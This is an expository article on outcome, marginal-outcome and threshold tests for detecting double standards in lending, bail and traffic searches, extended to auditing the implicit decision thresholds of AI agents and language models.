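# Outcome tests and threshold tests for detecting unequal treatment by AI agents

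## What a decision threshold is and how two simple tests look for a double standard

Outcome tests and threshold tests are statistical methods for finding out whether a decision-maker demands more evidence from one group than from another. The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test for bank lending in 1957, and researchers have since used it to study hiring, academic publishing and especially police searches. The same methods suit AI agents, meaning AI systems that make or carry out decisions about people, such as shortlisting a job applicant, approving a loan or refusing a request. These methods rest on one simple model of a decision, but an outsider may be able to recover only part of that model from records.

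### One model for loans and searches

A loan officer estimates from each application how likely the applicant is to repay, and approves the loan if the estimate is high enough. The technical name for this probability is *risk*, which means the probability that the outcome of interest occurs, given what the decision-maker can know. For a loan, the outcome is repayment, so a high risk is good, contrary to the everyday use of the word. For a police officer deciding whether to search a car, the outcome is finding contraband. The decision threshold is the level of risk at which the decision changes.

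Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, put this into two formulas. The risk is

$$R = \Pr(Y = 1 \mid X)$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 otherwise, and $X$ is everything the officer has to go on. An applicant from group $g$ gets the loan exactly when

$$R \ge t_g$$

The officer applies a double standard if $t_g$ differs between groups. Gaebler and Goel, following Becker, define discrimination as this double standard. The definition does not depend on motive, so it covers careless officers as well as hostile ones.

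Whether a higher threshold hurts or helps a group depends on whether people want the decision. Applicants want loans, so the group with the higher threshold is worse off because its members must appear more likely to repay before the bank will lend to them. People don't want to be searched, so the group with the lower threshold is worse off because officers search its members on weaker evidence. Being shortlisted for a job is like getting a loan, while being refused by a chat assistant is like being searched, with the probability of misuse as the risk.

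Auditors rarely see risks or thresholds, but they do see who received the decision and how it turned out. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) relates these observations to the threshold and the risk distribution, which is the spread of risk across a group's members. A group's decision rate is the share of its members who receive the decision, and it equals the part of the distribution above the threshold, $\Pr(R > t_g)$. Its outcome rate, which researchers on policing call the hit rate, is the share of those decisions that turn out as intended, and it equals the average risk of the people above the threshold, $E[R \mid R > t_g]$. Both rates depend on the shape of the distribution as well as the threshold, although the auditor wants to measure only the threshold.

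### Comparing decision rates

The benchmark test compares decision rates between groups. Suppose a bank approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants. The bank may be setting a higher bar for Black applicants, or the bar may be the same and a smaller share of Black applicants may clear it because their incomes are lower or their credit histories shorter. An auditor therefore compares applicants with similar credit scores, incomes and savings, and checks whether a gap in approval rates remains.

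That adjustment can account only for variables in the auditor's data. Pierson and colleagues give the example of evasiveness during a police stop. If evasive behaviour indicates contraband, is more common in one group, and isn't recorded in any database, then search rates will differ between the groups under a uniform threshold, even after the auditor adjusts for every recorded variable. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and it is worst in face-to-face decisions. It should be a smaller problem for an AI agent that reads only a written file, because an auditor can in principle obtain the same file. The auditor would still need to know how the file's contents relate to repayment.

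Adjusting for more variables may not fix the problem either. Gaebler and Goel describe officers who search pedestrians on weaker evidence in neighbourhoods with many minority residents but treat everyone within a neighbourhood alike. An auditor who adjusts for neighbourhood will find no discrimination and miss the difference in standards between neighbourhoods.

### Becker's outcome test

Becker (1993), in *Nobel Lecture*, argued that studies of mortgage discrimination should examine the loans banks had actually made, including defaults and interest rates, to see which group's loans earned more. A bank that discriminates accepts marginally profitable white applicants whom it would turn down if they were Black, so its loans to Black borrowers should be more profitable. The mortgage studies of his day instead compared minority and white applicants with similar incomes and credit backgrounds,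 and typically concluded that banks rejected Black applicants, though not Asian-American ones, too often.

Suppose a bank lends to white applicants who are at least 70% likely to repay, but to Black applicants only if they are at least 80% likely to. Among applicants between 70% and 80%, only the white ones get loans, which lowers the white repayment rate. If the two groups are otherwise alike, Black borrowers will repay more often. In searches, a double standard against Black drivers lowers their rate instead, because a lower threshold for searching them adds searches of unlikely suspects, and fewer of those find anything.

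The outcome test is appealing because the auditor doesn't need to know what the officer knew. The outcome shows whether the decision was a good bet, whatever went into it, including the person's evasiveness, and administrative databases often hold the outcome data. The test also seems easy to use in reverse, to rule out a double standard. *Consider default rates when assessing claims of disparate impact*, an article from the US think tank R Street, argues that equal or higher default rates on loans to minority borrowers mean there is no problem.

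Neither reading is reliable, because Becker's argument is about applicants right at the threshold, while repayment records give an average over everyone who got a loan, including people well above it.

### The same rule with different hit rates

*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives the standard example, which comes from policing. Drivers of each race come in two types that officers can easily tell apart. Some white drivers have a 1% chance of carrying contraband and the others have a 75% chance. For Black drivers, the chances are 1% and 50%. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%, whatever their race, so they leave the 1% drivers alone and search all the rest. Searches find contraband on 75% of the white drivers searched and 50% of the Black drivers searched. An auditor who runs the outcome test sees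 the lower hit rate for Black drivers and wrongly concludes that officers search them on weaker evidence, even though the threshold was 10% for everyone.

This is the problem of infra-marginality. Everyone whom the officers search in the example is far above the 10% line, so the hit rates describe the drivers and carry almost no information about the line. Moving the thresholds makes this plain:

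| Threshold for white drivers | Threshold for Black drivers | Hit rates (white, Black) | Double standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 75%, 50% | none |
| 60% | 10% | 75%, 50% | against Black drivers |
| 10% | 40% | 75%, 50% | against white drivers |

Police departments with these three policies would search exactly the same drivers, so no record of searches and finds could tell the departments apart. The outcome test finds bias against Black drivers in all three, although one department has no bias and another has the opposite bias.

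The same error occurs with smooth distributions, which are more realistic than a population with only two types. Gaebler and Goel draw two overlapping curves of repayment probability, one for each group, and apply a single 50% lending threshold to both. Borrowers in one group repay 71% of the time and borrowers in the other 64%, so the outcome test would wrongly indicate that the bank had been stricter with the first group. Such curves can differ for ordinary reasons. Simoiu and colleagues suggest that innocent minority drivers who expect unfair treatment may act nervously, which makes them harder to tell from guilty ones. One group may also have more practice at concealment.

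One attempt to rescue the outcome test is a 2001 model by Knowles and colleagues, summarised by Simoiu and colleagues, in which drivers weigh the benefit of carrying contraband against the chance of getting caught, and officers weigh finds against the cost of searching. If one group of drivers carries contraband more often, officers search that group more, which makes carrying less attractive. In equilibrium, every driver's risk equals the officers' search threshold. The average hit rate then equals the hit rate at the margin, so an auditor can infer a double standard from different hit rates. This relies on the strong assumption that drivers know exactly how likely a search is and respond rationally. The assumption is even less plausible for job applicants, who can hardly know how an AI agent will rate them.

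Later methods do not rely on that assumption. The threshold test estimates each group's risk distribution and threshold together. The robust outcome test reports a double standard only when the benchmark test and the outcome test both indicate one against the same group.

### Tastes, predictions and the law

Economists call a difference in thresholds taste-based discrimination, after Becker's idea that people will give up profit to avoid dealing with a group they dislike. Statistical discrimination means using group membership to predict risk. A lender may believe, correctly, that applicants from one group default more often, slightly raise its risk estimate for each of them, and then apply one threshold to everybody. That lender discriminates statistically but has no double standard in the model's sense, and tests for unequal thresholds are not designed to detect this. Statistical discrimination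 can still be unlawful or harmful. Simoiu and colleagues note that US police may not use race in search decisions outside narrow cases such as a specific suspect description. Becker notes that low expectations can be self-fulfilling, because people whom employers expect to be unproductive have less reason to invest in training.

A threshold gap does not require a "taste" for discrimination, a term that suits an AI agent badly. Gaebler and Goel describe a bank that applies a single cut-off to a score that understates one group's chance of repaying. Suppose applicants in that group who score 50% would in fact repay 60% of the time. A 50% cut-off is then a 60% cut-off for them, and the bank has a double standard that nobody there intended.

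US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination by intent. Disparate treatment is treating people differently because of their group, as when a bank sets a higher bar for Black applicants out of animus. Disparate-impact liability doesn't require intent. Rouzer (2026), on behalf of a consumer-law group in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, defines it as covering practices that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. Gaebler and Goel hold that a measured threshold gap can strengthen either kind of claim but cannot show which one applies, because hostility and a faulty score can produce the same gap.

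That ambiguity matters more now that several federal agencies have turned against disparate impact, because where only disparate treatment counts, the cause of a threshold gap matters as much as its existence. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test" from its equal credit rules and stated that the underlying act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to its *12 CFR Part 1002*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig cautions in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that courts may disagree, and two non-profit organisations sued over the rule in October. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing such claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rules, which mortgage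 bankers are now fighting in court, according to Lee (2026) in *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*.

### Thresholds that nobody programmed

A language model told only to sort applicants has no explicit cut-off like the one a lender can write into its scoring software. But if it accepts or rejects applicants based on its estimates of their risk, it has an implicit threshold, which is the level of estimated risk at which its decision changes.

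An implicit threshold amounts to a judgement about the cost of mistakes. Let a needless action cost $c_{FP}$ and a missed one $c_{FN}$. At risk $p$, acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ and holding back has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$, so acting is the cheaper choice when

$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}$$

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula to emergency triage. If a missed emergency counts ten times as much as an unnecessary hospital referral, the threshold is 1 in 11. The researchers gave written descriptions of patients to six language models, each at three reasoning settings. In one query, they asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care. In a separate query, they asked for a recommendation without mentioning how bad either error would be. They then looked for the single threshold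 on the stated probabilities that best reproduced the recommendations.

The defaults varied widely between models, and even with the amount of reasoning. In an earlier study, the consumer service ChatGPT Health caught about 48% of emergencies and needlessly sent about 10% of other patients to hospital. Yamin and colleagues compared it with other model families, which caught 94–100% of emergencies with false-alarm rates of 12–28%. All the models they tested, including the one that reportedly powered the service, were very good at ranking patients by urgency, so they conclude that much of the service's failure came from where it set its threshold. They don't attribute all of the failure to the threshold, because the service also missed emergencies that its reported model's probabilities would have caught at the same false-alarm rate. The descriptions varied the patient's race and sex, so an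 auditor could use the same method to fit a separate threshold for each group.

A single threshold is a fair description of some models but only a loose summary of others. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 differently worded questions about each case and inferred a degree of belief from the answers. They defined the threshold as the degree of belief at which a model acts half the time. The strongest models came close to a clean cut-off. In weaker models, the likelihood of acting rose gradually and noisily with belief, and the threshold shifted with the wording. Presenting the same choice as a bet often raised it.

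A model may not apply the threshold stated in its prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes small open models that had to decide whether to answer under a stated threshold. When that threshold rose by 0.40, the threshold that OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 models actually applied rose by only 0.07 to 0.31, and Tulu 3's fell. More capable models do better. Yamin and colleagues found that GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning switched on followed a requested cost ratio closely over most of its range, while Claude models moved in the right direction but not as far. An auditor therefore has reason to estimate the threshold a model actually uses, even when its instructions state one.

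All of these estimates express the threshold in the model's own probabilities, most of which Yamin and colleagues found to be poorly calibrated. An AI agent could therefore apply the same cut-off to everyone on its own scale and still hold one group to a stricter standard of true risk, like the bank with the faulty score. Detecting this requires records of outcomes, such as who repaid.

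## Loan repayment records: the outcome test and the marginal borrower

Richard Peterson applied Becker's idea to lending in a 1981 study of sex discrimination in consumer loans, and he warned of the problem now called infra-marginality. The argument became prominent after economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston reported in 1992 that mortgage lenders turned down Black and Hispanic applicants more often than the applicants' recorded finances could explain. Sceptics pointed out that default rates were no lower for minority borrowers than for white ones. Galster (1996), in *Comparing Loan Performance Between Races as a Test for Discrimination*, traces this reply through Becker to a *Forbes* article that relied on simple averages.

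### Defaults on government-insured mortgages

Berkovec, Canner and colleagues (1994), in *Race, Redlining, and Residential Mortgage Loan Performance*, tried to study borrowers closer to the margin of approval than the average borrower. They used mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a US government agency whose borrowers tend to be relatively risky. *Mortgage Discrimination and FHA Loan Performance* (1996) restates their model and main results.

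In the model, a lender sees each applicant's creditworthiness $C$, while a researcher sees only part of it:

$$C = X\beta + \varepsilon$$

Here $X$ stands for the recorded characteristics, such as income and loan size, $\beta$ for their weights, and $\varepsilon$ for whatever only the lender knows. Applicants with a high $C$ get an ordinary mortgage, those in the middle get an FHA-insured one, and the rest are rejected. A prejudiced lender raises both thresholds for minority applicants. Raising the lower threshold excludes the weakest minority applicants from FHA loans, and raising the upper one moves some stronger minority applicants, who should have had an ordinary mortgage, into the FHA group. Both changes make minority FHA borrowers more creditworthy on average. So if lenders are prejudiced, and the groups are otherwise alike in $\varepsilon$, minority FHA borrowers should default less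 often than white FHA borrowers with the same $X$.

The data covered nearly 220,000 loans made between 1987 and 1989, with defaults recorded up to early 1993. Among the 1987 loans, 9.0% of Black borrowers and 4.3% of white borrowers defaulted. After Berkovec and colleagues adjusted for about 100 variables describing the loan, the borrower and the neighbourhood, the gap shrank to about 2 percentage points but didn't reverse. The adjusted odds of default were about 40% higher for Black borrowers than for white borrowers in the 1987 and 1988 loans, and about 90% higher in the 1989 loans. No other racial or ethnic group differed consistently from white borrowers. Lenders also tended to lose more on each defaulted loan to a Black borrower, so smaller losses did not offset the higher default rate.

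This was the opposite of what the model predicts for prejudiced lenders, and the researchers concluded that their results were evidence against substantial bias in mortgage lending. They acknowledged that the FHA files lacked adequate credit histories, and estimated that this omission inflated the effect of being Black by as much as 40%, not enough to change its sign. They also acknowledged that their test could miss discrimination that leaves the mix of accepted borrowers unchanged, and that it could not rule out statistical discrimination.

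In a follow-up study, *Discrimination, Competition, And Loan Performance In Fha Mortgage Lending*, Berkovec, Canner and colleagues (1998) used competition to try to separate prejudice from statistical discrimination. Prejudice costs a lender money, so it should be more pronounced where lenders face few rivals, whereas statistical discrimination should not depend on rivals in this way. The study therefore examined whether loan performance by race varied with the concentration of the local mortgage market. This comparison removes the effect of any unrecorded difference between borrowers that is the same in every market, but it also removes the effect of any prejudice that is equally strong everywhere. The study could not reject the hypothesis of no prejudice, which is weaker than showing that there was none.

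### What the critics objected to

In 1993 Galster objected to arguments from default rates, and his 1996 article challenged the FHA study directly. In the article's invented example, white applicants need a creditworthiness score of 20 for an FHA loan and 60 for an ordinary mortgage. The table shows who gets an FHA loan if the lender uses the same minimum scores for minority applicants, and if it raises them to 25 and 65.

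| Bars for minority applicants | Minority FHA borrowers | White FHA borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 60 (same as white) | 22, 32, 42 (average 32) | 32, 50, 59 (average 47) |
| 25 and 65 (stricter) | 32, 42, 61 (average 45) | 32, 50, 59 (average 47) |

Discrimination raises the minority average from 32 to 45, as the theory predicts, but that is still below the white average of 47. Minority borrowers would therefore still default more often than white borrowers, even under a lender that openly discriminates against them.

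Berkovec and colleagues knew that simple averages have this problem, so they compared borrowers with the same recorded characteristics. Galster argued that this adjustment creates a dilemma. The FHA test depends on discrimination leaving a trace in $\varepsilon$, the part of creditworthiness that the researcher can't see. If the researcher could see everything, $\varepsilon$ would vanish, and two borrowers with the same $X$ would be equally likely to default whether or not the lender discriminated. If the researcher sees little, $\varepsilon$ is large and may differ between the races for many reasons besides the lender's behaviour. Any disadvantage of Black borrowers that the files don't record raises their default rate and can hide the effect of a stricter lending standard.

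The FHA researchers conceded much of this in a footnote. Minority applicants had riskier recorded characteristics on average, so their unrecorded ones were probably riskier too. Leaving out the unrecorded characteristics hides discrimination in a study of defaults but exaggerates it in a study of approvals, such as the Boston one, so the two studies could reach opposite conclusions about the same lenders.

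Quigley (1996) went further in *Mortgage Performance and Housing Market Discrimination*, concluding that higher default rates among Black households are no evidence about how lenders treated them. Bradford and Shlay complained that neither side had based its models on how FHA lending works, including how lenders market the loans and where they make money. This matters particularly for the outcome test because the government insures these loans, so a default may cost the lender much less than it does in the model. A lender with little to lose has less reason to base its approval threshold on default risk.

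Simoiu and colleagues credit Ayres (2002) with the first detailed discussion of infra-marginality, but note that Galster and, in a 1993 paper, Carr and colleagues were already aware of it.

The FHA study still shows that Black borrowers with FHA loans from the late 1980s defaulted more often than white borrowers who looked similar on file. That is evidence against a scenario in which the groups were otherwise alike and lenders set a much higher standard for Black applicants, but it doesn't show that the standards were equal. Under the robust outcome test, the evidence from the 1990s would be inconclusive, because approval rates suggested a higher standard for Black applicants and default rates suggested a lower one.

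Pope and Sydnor (2011) later studied approvals in online lending. They found that lenders on Prosper.com, a US website where people lend to one another, were more likely to reject Black applicants than white applicants with similar recorded characteristics. Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, point out that one cannot tell from such studies whether the gap is caused by missing variables, statistical discrimination or a double standard.

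### Finding the borrowers at the margin

The marginal outcome test compares outcomes only among people close to the threshold, instead of averaging over all borrowers. These people aren't labeled in the records, but they can be identified indirectly when a lender assigns applications to its loan examiners as if at random.

Suppose two examiners each receive 100 white and 100 Black applicants. Chance decides who gets which file, so both examiners face the same mix of risks within each group. One examiner is strict and the other lenient:

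| Applicants | Strict examiner | Lenient examiner | Extra loans | Extra loans repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50 approved, 45 repaid | 60 approved, 52 repaid | 10 | 7 (70%) |
| Black | 40 approved, 33 repaid | 50 approved, 41 repaid | 10 | 8 (80%) |

The lenient examiner approves ten more people in each group. Those ten are marginal, because they get a loan from one examiner and not from the other. The auditor can't say which ten they are, but can work out their repayment rate by subtraction:

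$$\text{marginal repayment rate} = \frac{\text{repaid}_{\text{lenient}} - \text{repaid}_{\text{strict}}}{\text{approved}_{\text{lenient}} - \text{approved}_{\text{strict}}}$$

The repayment rate among marginal borrowers is $(52-45)/(60-50)$, or 70%, for white applicants and 80% for Black applicants, so Black applicants face a higher bar. The ordinary outcome test would have suggested a higher bar for white applicants, because the lenient examiner's white borrowers repay 87% of the time on average and the Black borrowers 82%.

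The subtraction is valid only under three conditions. Applicants must be assigned to examiners as if at random, or the lenient examiner may have made more loans because they saw better applicants. The examiner must affect repayment only through the decision to lend, not, for instance, by chasing late payers. The lenient examiner must also approve everyone the strict one would approve, a condition economists call monotonicity. If monotonicity fails, the ten extra loans might be the net result of adding twenty borrowers and dropping ten, and the result of the subtraction would not apply to either group. Even when all three conditions hold, the 70% is an average over people between the two examiners' thresholds. An auditor can get closer to a single threshold by using many examiners who differ slightly in strictness.

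### A British lender and American bail judges

Dobbie and colleagues applied this method to a high-cost lender in the United Kingdom. The lender used a blind rotation system to assign first-time applicants to examiners of the same nationality within each branch. Examiners decided on the spot whether to accept or reject each applicant, but did not set the loan amount, interest rate or repayment schedule. The outcome was long-run profit, which the researchers measured using all later cash flows from the borrower.

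Marginal immigrant applicants earned the lender £570 more than marginal applicants born in the country, nearly four times as much. Marginal older applicants earned it £347 more than marginal younger ones, more than twice as much. Marginal women and men were equally profitable. So the lender held immigrants and older people to a higher standard of profitability and lost money by doing so. A conventional regression on the same records gave much smaller gaps.

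The gaps disappeared when Dobbie and colleagues replaced long-run profit with short-run default, the measure the lender used to evaluate its examiners. Immigrant and older applicants were more likely to default early than other applicants with the same expected long-run profit. Examiners who tried to avoid early defaults would therefore turn away profitable applicants from those groups, even if they had no dislike of them. Their decisions closely matched a rule that minimises early default. The finding of a double standard therefore depends on which outcome the auditor chooses. An AI agent trained to predict early default could produce the same gaps in long-run profit, even if it applied one cut-off to everybody.

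The design came from research on bail. In *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (2018), Arnold, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The outcome was misconduct before trial, such as a new crime or a missed court date. Courts assigned cases to judges roughly at random, and release rates varied almost continuously from the strictest judges to the most lenient. If judges are biased against Black defendants, marginal white defendants should commit more misconduct than marginal Black defendants. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang concluded that the judges were biased against Black defendants.

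### What a gap at the margin proves

Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020) disputed that conclusion in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*. They accepted that random assignment helps to find marginal defendants, but argued that these defendants' outcomes might be uninformative about bias even if an auditor knew them perfectly.

Jail can disrupt defendants' families or make them lose their jobs, so a judge may accept a higher risk of misconduct from those with more to lose. Suppose a judge releases defendants with jobs if their risk is at most 30%, and defendants without jobs if it is at most 20%, whatever their race. Suppose also that jobs are equally common in both groups, but that all the white defendants close to their cut-off have jobs and none of the Black defendants close to theirs do. The marginal misconduct rates are then 30% for white defendants and 20%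 for Black defendants. The test indicates bias against Black defendants, although the judge would make the same decision for any two defendants with the same risk and job status, regardless of race.

In symbols, let $R(r,v)$ be the risk of misconduct for a defendant of race $r$ with other characteristics $v$. A flexible model has the judge release the defendant when

$$R(r,v) \le t(r,v)$$

so that the threshold may depend on anything the judge sees. Canay and colleagues prove that under this model the marginal gap can be positive, negative or zero, whether the judge is unbiased, biased against Black defendants or biased against white ones. The test works if the threshold depends only on race:

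$$R(r,v) \le t(r)$$

The gap in marginal misconduct then equals the difference between the two thresholds. Thresholds can still differ between judges and vary with recorded characteristics that the auditor adjusts for, but they must not vary with anything the auditor can't see.

Prediction errors can violate this condition as easily as sympathy for working parents can. There is evidence that judges overestimate the risk of defendants who face a serious charge but have little criminal history. This mistake has the same effect as a stricter threshold for those defendants, and it can distort the test even if it has nothing to do with race.

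*What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* (Hull, 2021) answers this by defining bias differently. Hull starts from the judge's assigned task, which in bail cases is to limit misconduct. A judge is unbiased if the judge's ranking of defendants accurately predicts misconduct given some set of information, including race, and the judge applies one cut-off to everybody. Under such a judge, defendants at the margin have the same misconduct rate regardless of race. A gap therefore proves that the judge is predicting inaccurately, using more than one cut-off, or both. Hull doesn't need to assume anything about how the threshold varies with unseen characteristics.

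Canay and colleagues need to assume that the threshold doesn't depend on anything hidden from the auditor, because they call a judge biased only if race changes the decision standard for people who are otherwise the same. Hull doesn't need this assumption, because he counts any departure from accurate prediction as bias if it produces a racial gap at the margin. Canay and colleagues would therefore call the judge who makes allowances for jobs unbiased and the test wrong, while Hull would say that the judge has strayed from the official task and that the test has correctly detected the resulting racial gap.

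Hull also objects that the stricter definition requires a decision about what counts as the judge's information. A judge might overlook some of the evidence but predict accurately from the rest and use one cut-off. Measured against all the evidence, this judge's threshold appears to vary from case to case, so Canay and colleagues would have to call the test uninformative. Hull's definition doesn't count this judge as biased, which seems right. Its drawback is that a gap is little help in identifying the cause, which may be dislike or a mistaken belief.

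A judge who ranks defendants accurately by risk releases the safest first, so each additional release should carry a higher risk than the last. If misconduct among marginal defendants doesn't rise as judges become more lenient, the judges are not ranking defendants accurately. Canay and colleagues observed that the estimates in the bail study do not appear to rise steadily, which they think casts doubt on the model that the outcome test requires. Hull interprets a failure of this check as a sign of mistaken predictions, or of judges pursuing some other aim, more than of a simple difference in thresholds.

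The dispute matters less for lending. Canay and colleagues themselves think a threshold that depends only on group may reasonably describe how loan officers decide, since they have a measurable goal, incentives to pursue it and detailed data on earlier applicants. The description fits a credit-scoring system that compares a score with a single cut-off even better. It may not fit a language model that reads a whole application and recommends a decision, because the model's standard could shift with details that have nothing to do with repayment.

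Passing a marginal outcome test also doesn't prove equal treatment. In a study of Texas traffic stops that Hull discusses, state troopers searched drivers almost at random but searched minority drivers more often. Random searches have the same hit rate at the margin as on average, no matter how many there are, and the marginal outcome test found no racial gap. Accurate statistical discrimination also passes the test. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) instead compares the release rates of white and Black defendants in New York City who had the same potential for misconduct. By that measure, about two-thirds of the racial gap in release rates was due to discrimination, some of it statistical.

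### Applicants without a repayment record

A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, a term Hull traces to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. Becker's test avoids the problem because it looks only at loans the bank made. But an auditor still faces it when asking what the risk distribution of all applicants is, or whether a different rule would have done better. Gaebler and Goel, for example, had to estimate risk among loan applicants from the repayments of those who got loans.

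Random assignment to examiners recovers some of the missing outcomes. Lenient examiners approve some people whom strict ones would refuse, and their files show how those loans turned out. Dobbie and colleagues used the loans approved by the most lenient examiners to test a machine-learning rule that predicted long-run profit. They estimated that if the rule replaced the examiners, the lender would earn about 61% more per applicant in marginal cases and over 21% more across all applicants. They also estimated that the rule would remove the bias against immigrants and older people. The method can't recover outcomes for applicants whom even the most lenient examiner turns down.

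Selective labels can also cause double standards in automated decisions. A developer who trains a scoring system on past loans has no outcomes for the people earlier lenders refused, so the scores may be wrong for similar applicants, and more wrong for one group than another. Hull shows that for a system with a single cut-off, the marginal outcome test amounts to checking the scores at that cut-off, by comparing how often applicants from each group who score exactly there repay.

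Running that check on an AI agent takes some planning, because a lender that replaces its examiners with one agent loses the variation between strict and lenient examiners. Hull's ideal experiment would restore that variation by getting a decision-maker to approve more or fewer people in a randomly chosen set of cases. This is easy to arrange for an AI agent with an adjustable cut-off. The lender could lower the cut-off slightly for a random sample of applicants, lend to the extra people who qualify, and compare their repayment by group. It would have to accept some additional defaults and wait long enough for them to appear.

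## Traffic stops in North Carolina: the threshold test

Search rates and hit rates can point to the wrong group even when they agree with each other. Simoiu and colleagues draw two imaginary police departments that stop red drivers and blue drivers. An auditor would see the same records in both. Officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and they find contraband in 39% of their searches of red drivers and 44% of their searches of blue drivers. Yet the two departments have opposite double standards:

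| | First department | Second department |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for red drivers | 30% | 30% |
| Threshold for blue drivers | 35% | 25% |
| Risk of red drivers (average, standard deviation) | 35%, 9 points | 35%, 9 points |
| Risk of blue drivers (average, standard deviation) | 39%, 9 points | 34%, 18 points |
| Double standard | against red drivers | against blue drivers |

The difference comes from the blue drivers, whose risks vary much more in the second department, so officers there can easily tell the innocent from the guilty. Many blue drivers are obviously harmless, which keeps their search rate down despite the low threshold, and others are obviously suspicious, which keeps their hit rate up. The benchmark test and the outcome test both indicate a double standard against red drivers in both departments. The robust outcome test does too, because these curves violate the condition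 it depends on.

Simoiu and colleagues designed the threshold test to tell such departments apart.

### A model of each stop

The test starts from a model of what happens when an officer from department $d$ stops a driver of race $r$:

1. The officer forms an estimate $p$ of the probability that the driver has contraband. The model treats $p$ as a random draw from the risk distribution for that race and department.
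2. The officer searches the driver if $p$ is at least $t_{rd}$, the department's threshold for that race.
3. If there is a search, it turns up contraband with probability $p$.

The risk distribution is a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. Its shape depends on the average risk, $\phi_{rd}$, and the concentration, $\lambda_{rd}$. The higher the concentration, the more closely drivers' risks cluster around the average.

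The random draw represents everything the officer noticed, such as a nervous manner or a criminal record. An auditor therefore doesn't need a record of these details, which avoids the omitted-variable problem in the benchmark test. The third step relies on a stronger assumption, that officers judge risk correctly. If they overestimate one group's risk, their mistake appears in the model as a lower threshold for that group.

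For any values of $\phi$, $\lambda$ and $t$, the model predicts a search rate $s$ and a hit rate $h$:

$$s = 1 - I_t(\phi, \lambda), \qquad h = \phi \cdot \frac{1 - I_t(\mu, \lambda + 1)}{1 - I_t(\phi, \lambda)}, \qquad \mu = \frac{\phi\lambda + 1}{\lambda + 1}$$

Here $I_t$ is the share of the beta distribution that lies below $t$. The first formula gives the area above the threshold, and the second gives the average risk of the drivers in that area. The auditor looks for the thresholds and distributions whose predictions best match the records. The test needs only the number of stops, searches and finds for each race in each department.

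### How other departments supply the missing information

Each combination of race and department has three unknowns, $\phi$, $\lambda$ and $t$, but only two observed rates. With 4 racial groups and 100 departments, there are 1,200 unknowns and 800 observations. Many different sets of thresholds would therefore fit the records equally well, as in the two imaginary departments.

Simoiu and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that each risk distribution combines an effect of race with an effect of the department:

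$$\log\frac{\phi_{rd}}{1-\phi_{rd}} = \phi_r + \phi_d, \qquad \log \lambda_{rd} = \lambda_r + \lambda_d$$

The first equation constrains the odds of carrying contraband. If the average risk among stopped Black drivers corresponds to odds 1.2 times those of stopped white drivers in one department, the ratio must be 1.2 in every other department. The second equation constrains concentration in the same way. Departments can still differ in whom they stop, but each department's effect must be the same for all races. The thresholds can vary by both race and department.

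With $R$ races and $D$ departments, the risk distributions now depend on only $2(D + R - 1)$ numbers. The formula subtracts 1 because the largest department is the reference point and has no effect of its own. For North Carolina, the formula gives 206 numbers. Adding the 400 thresholds gives 606 unknowns, fewer than the 800 observations.

Once a group's risk distribution is known, its search rate determines the threshold. If officers search 4% of the group, the threshold is the point with 4% of the distribution above it. The 400 search rates therefore determine the 400 thresholds, which leaves the 400 hit rates for estimating the 206 numbers that define the distributions.

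An auditor can learn about how spread out the risks are by comparing hit rates from departments with different search rates. Suppose a third imaginary department stops the same mix of blue drivers as one of the first two, but searches only the riskiest 10%. About 56% of those searches will find contraband if the risks have the first department's narrow spread, and about 67% will if they have the second's wide spread. The third department's hit rate therefore lets the auditor work out which spread is right, and which threshold the other department applied. Real departments don't stop the same mix of drivers, so the test needs the two equations above.

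There are enough observations for the number of unknowns only with at least three groups and five departments. With two groups, there are $4D + 2$ unknowns and $4D$ observations, so the auditor is two observations short however many departments there are. An auditor who compared men and women across many employers using the same AI screening agent would have the same shortfall, and would have to compare more groups or bring in other information.

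The threshold test is a Bayesian model, so the North Carolina analysis also relies on a prior for every unknown, which is a range of plausible values set before anyone looks at the data. The priors for departments also pull estimates for places with few stops towards the statewide pattern. Most of the priors are very wide. The one for a racial group's average risk, for example, runs from about 2% to 98%. Simoiu and colleagues report that even wider priors did not change their main results.

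### Thresholds in 100 police departments

North Carolina recorded 9.5 million traffic stops between 2009 and 2014. Simoiu and colleagues excluded the state patrol, which made nearly half of the stops but only 12% of the searches. They studied the 100 largest local departments, which made 4.5 million stops. Officers searched drivers or their vehicles in 4.1% of these stops, and 29% of the searches turned up contraband.

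| Drivers | Stops | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,227,214 | 3.1% | 32% | 15% (14–16%) |
| Black | 1,810,608 | 5.4% | 29% | 7% (3–10%) |
| Hispanic | 384,186 | 4.1% | 19% | 6% (5–8%) |
| Asian | 67,508 | 1.7% | 26% | 13% (11–16%) |

The thresholds are averages over departments, weighted by each department's number of stops. The intervals contain the true averages with 95% probability if the model is correct.

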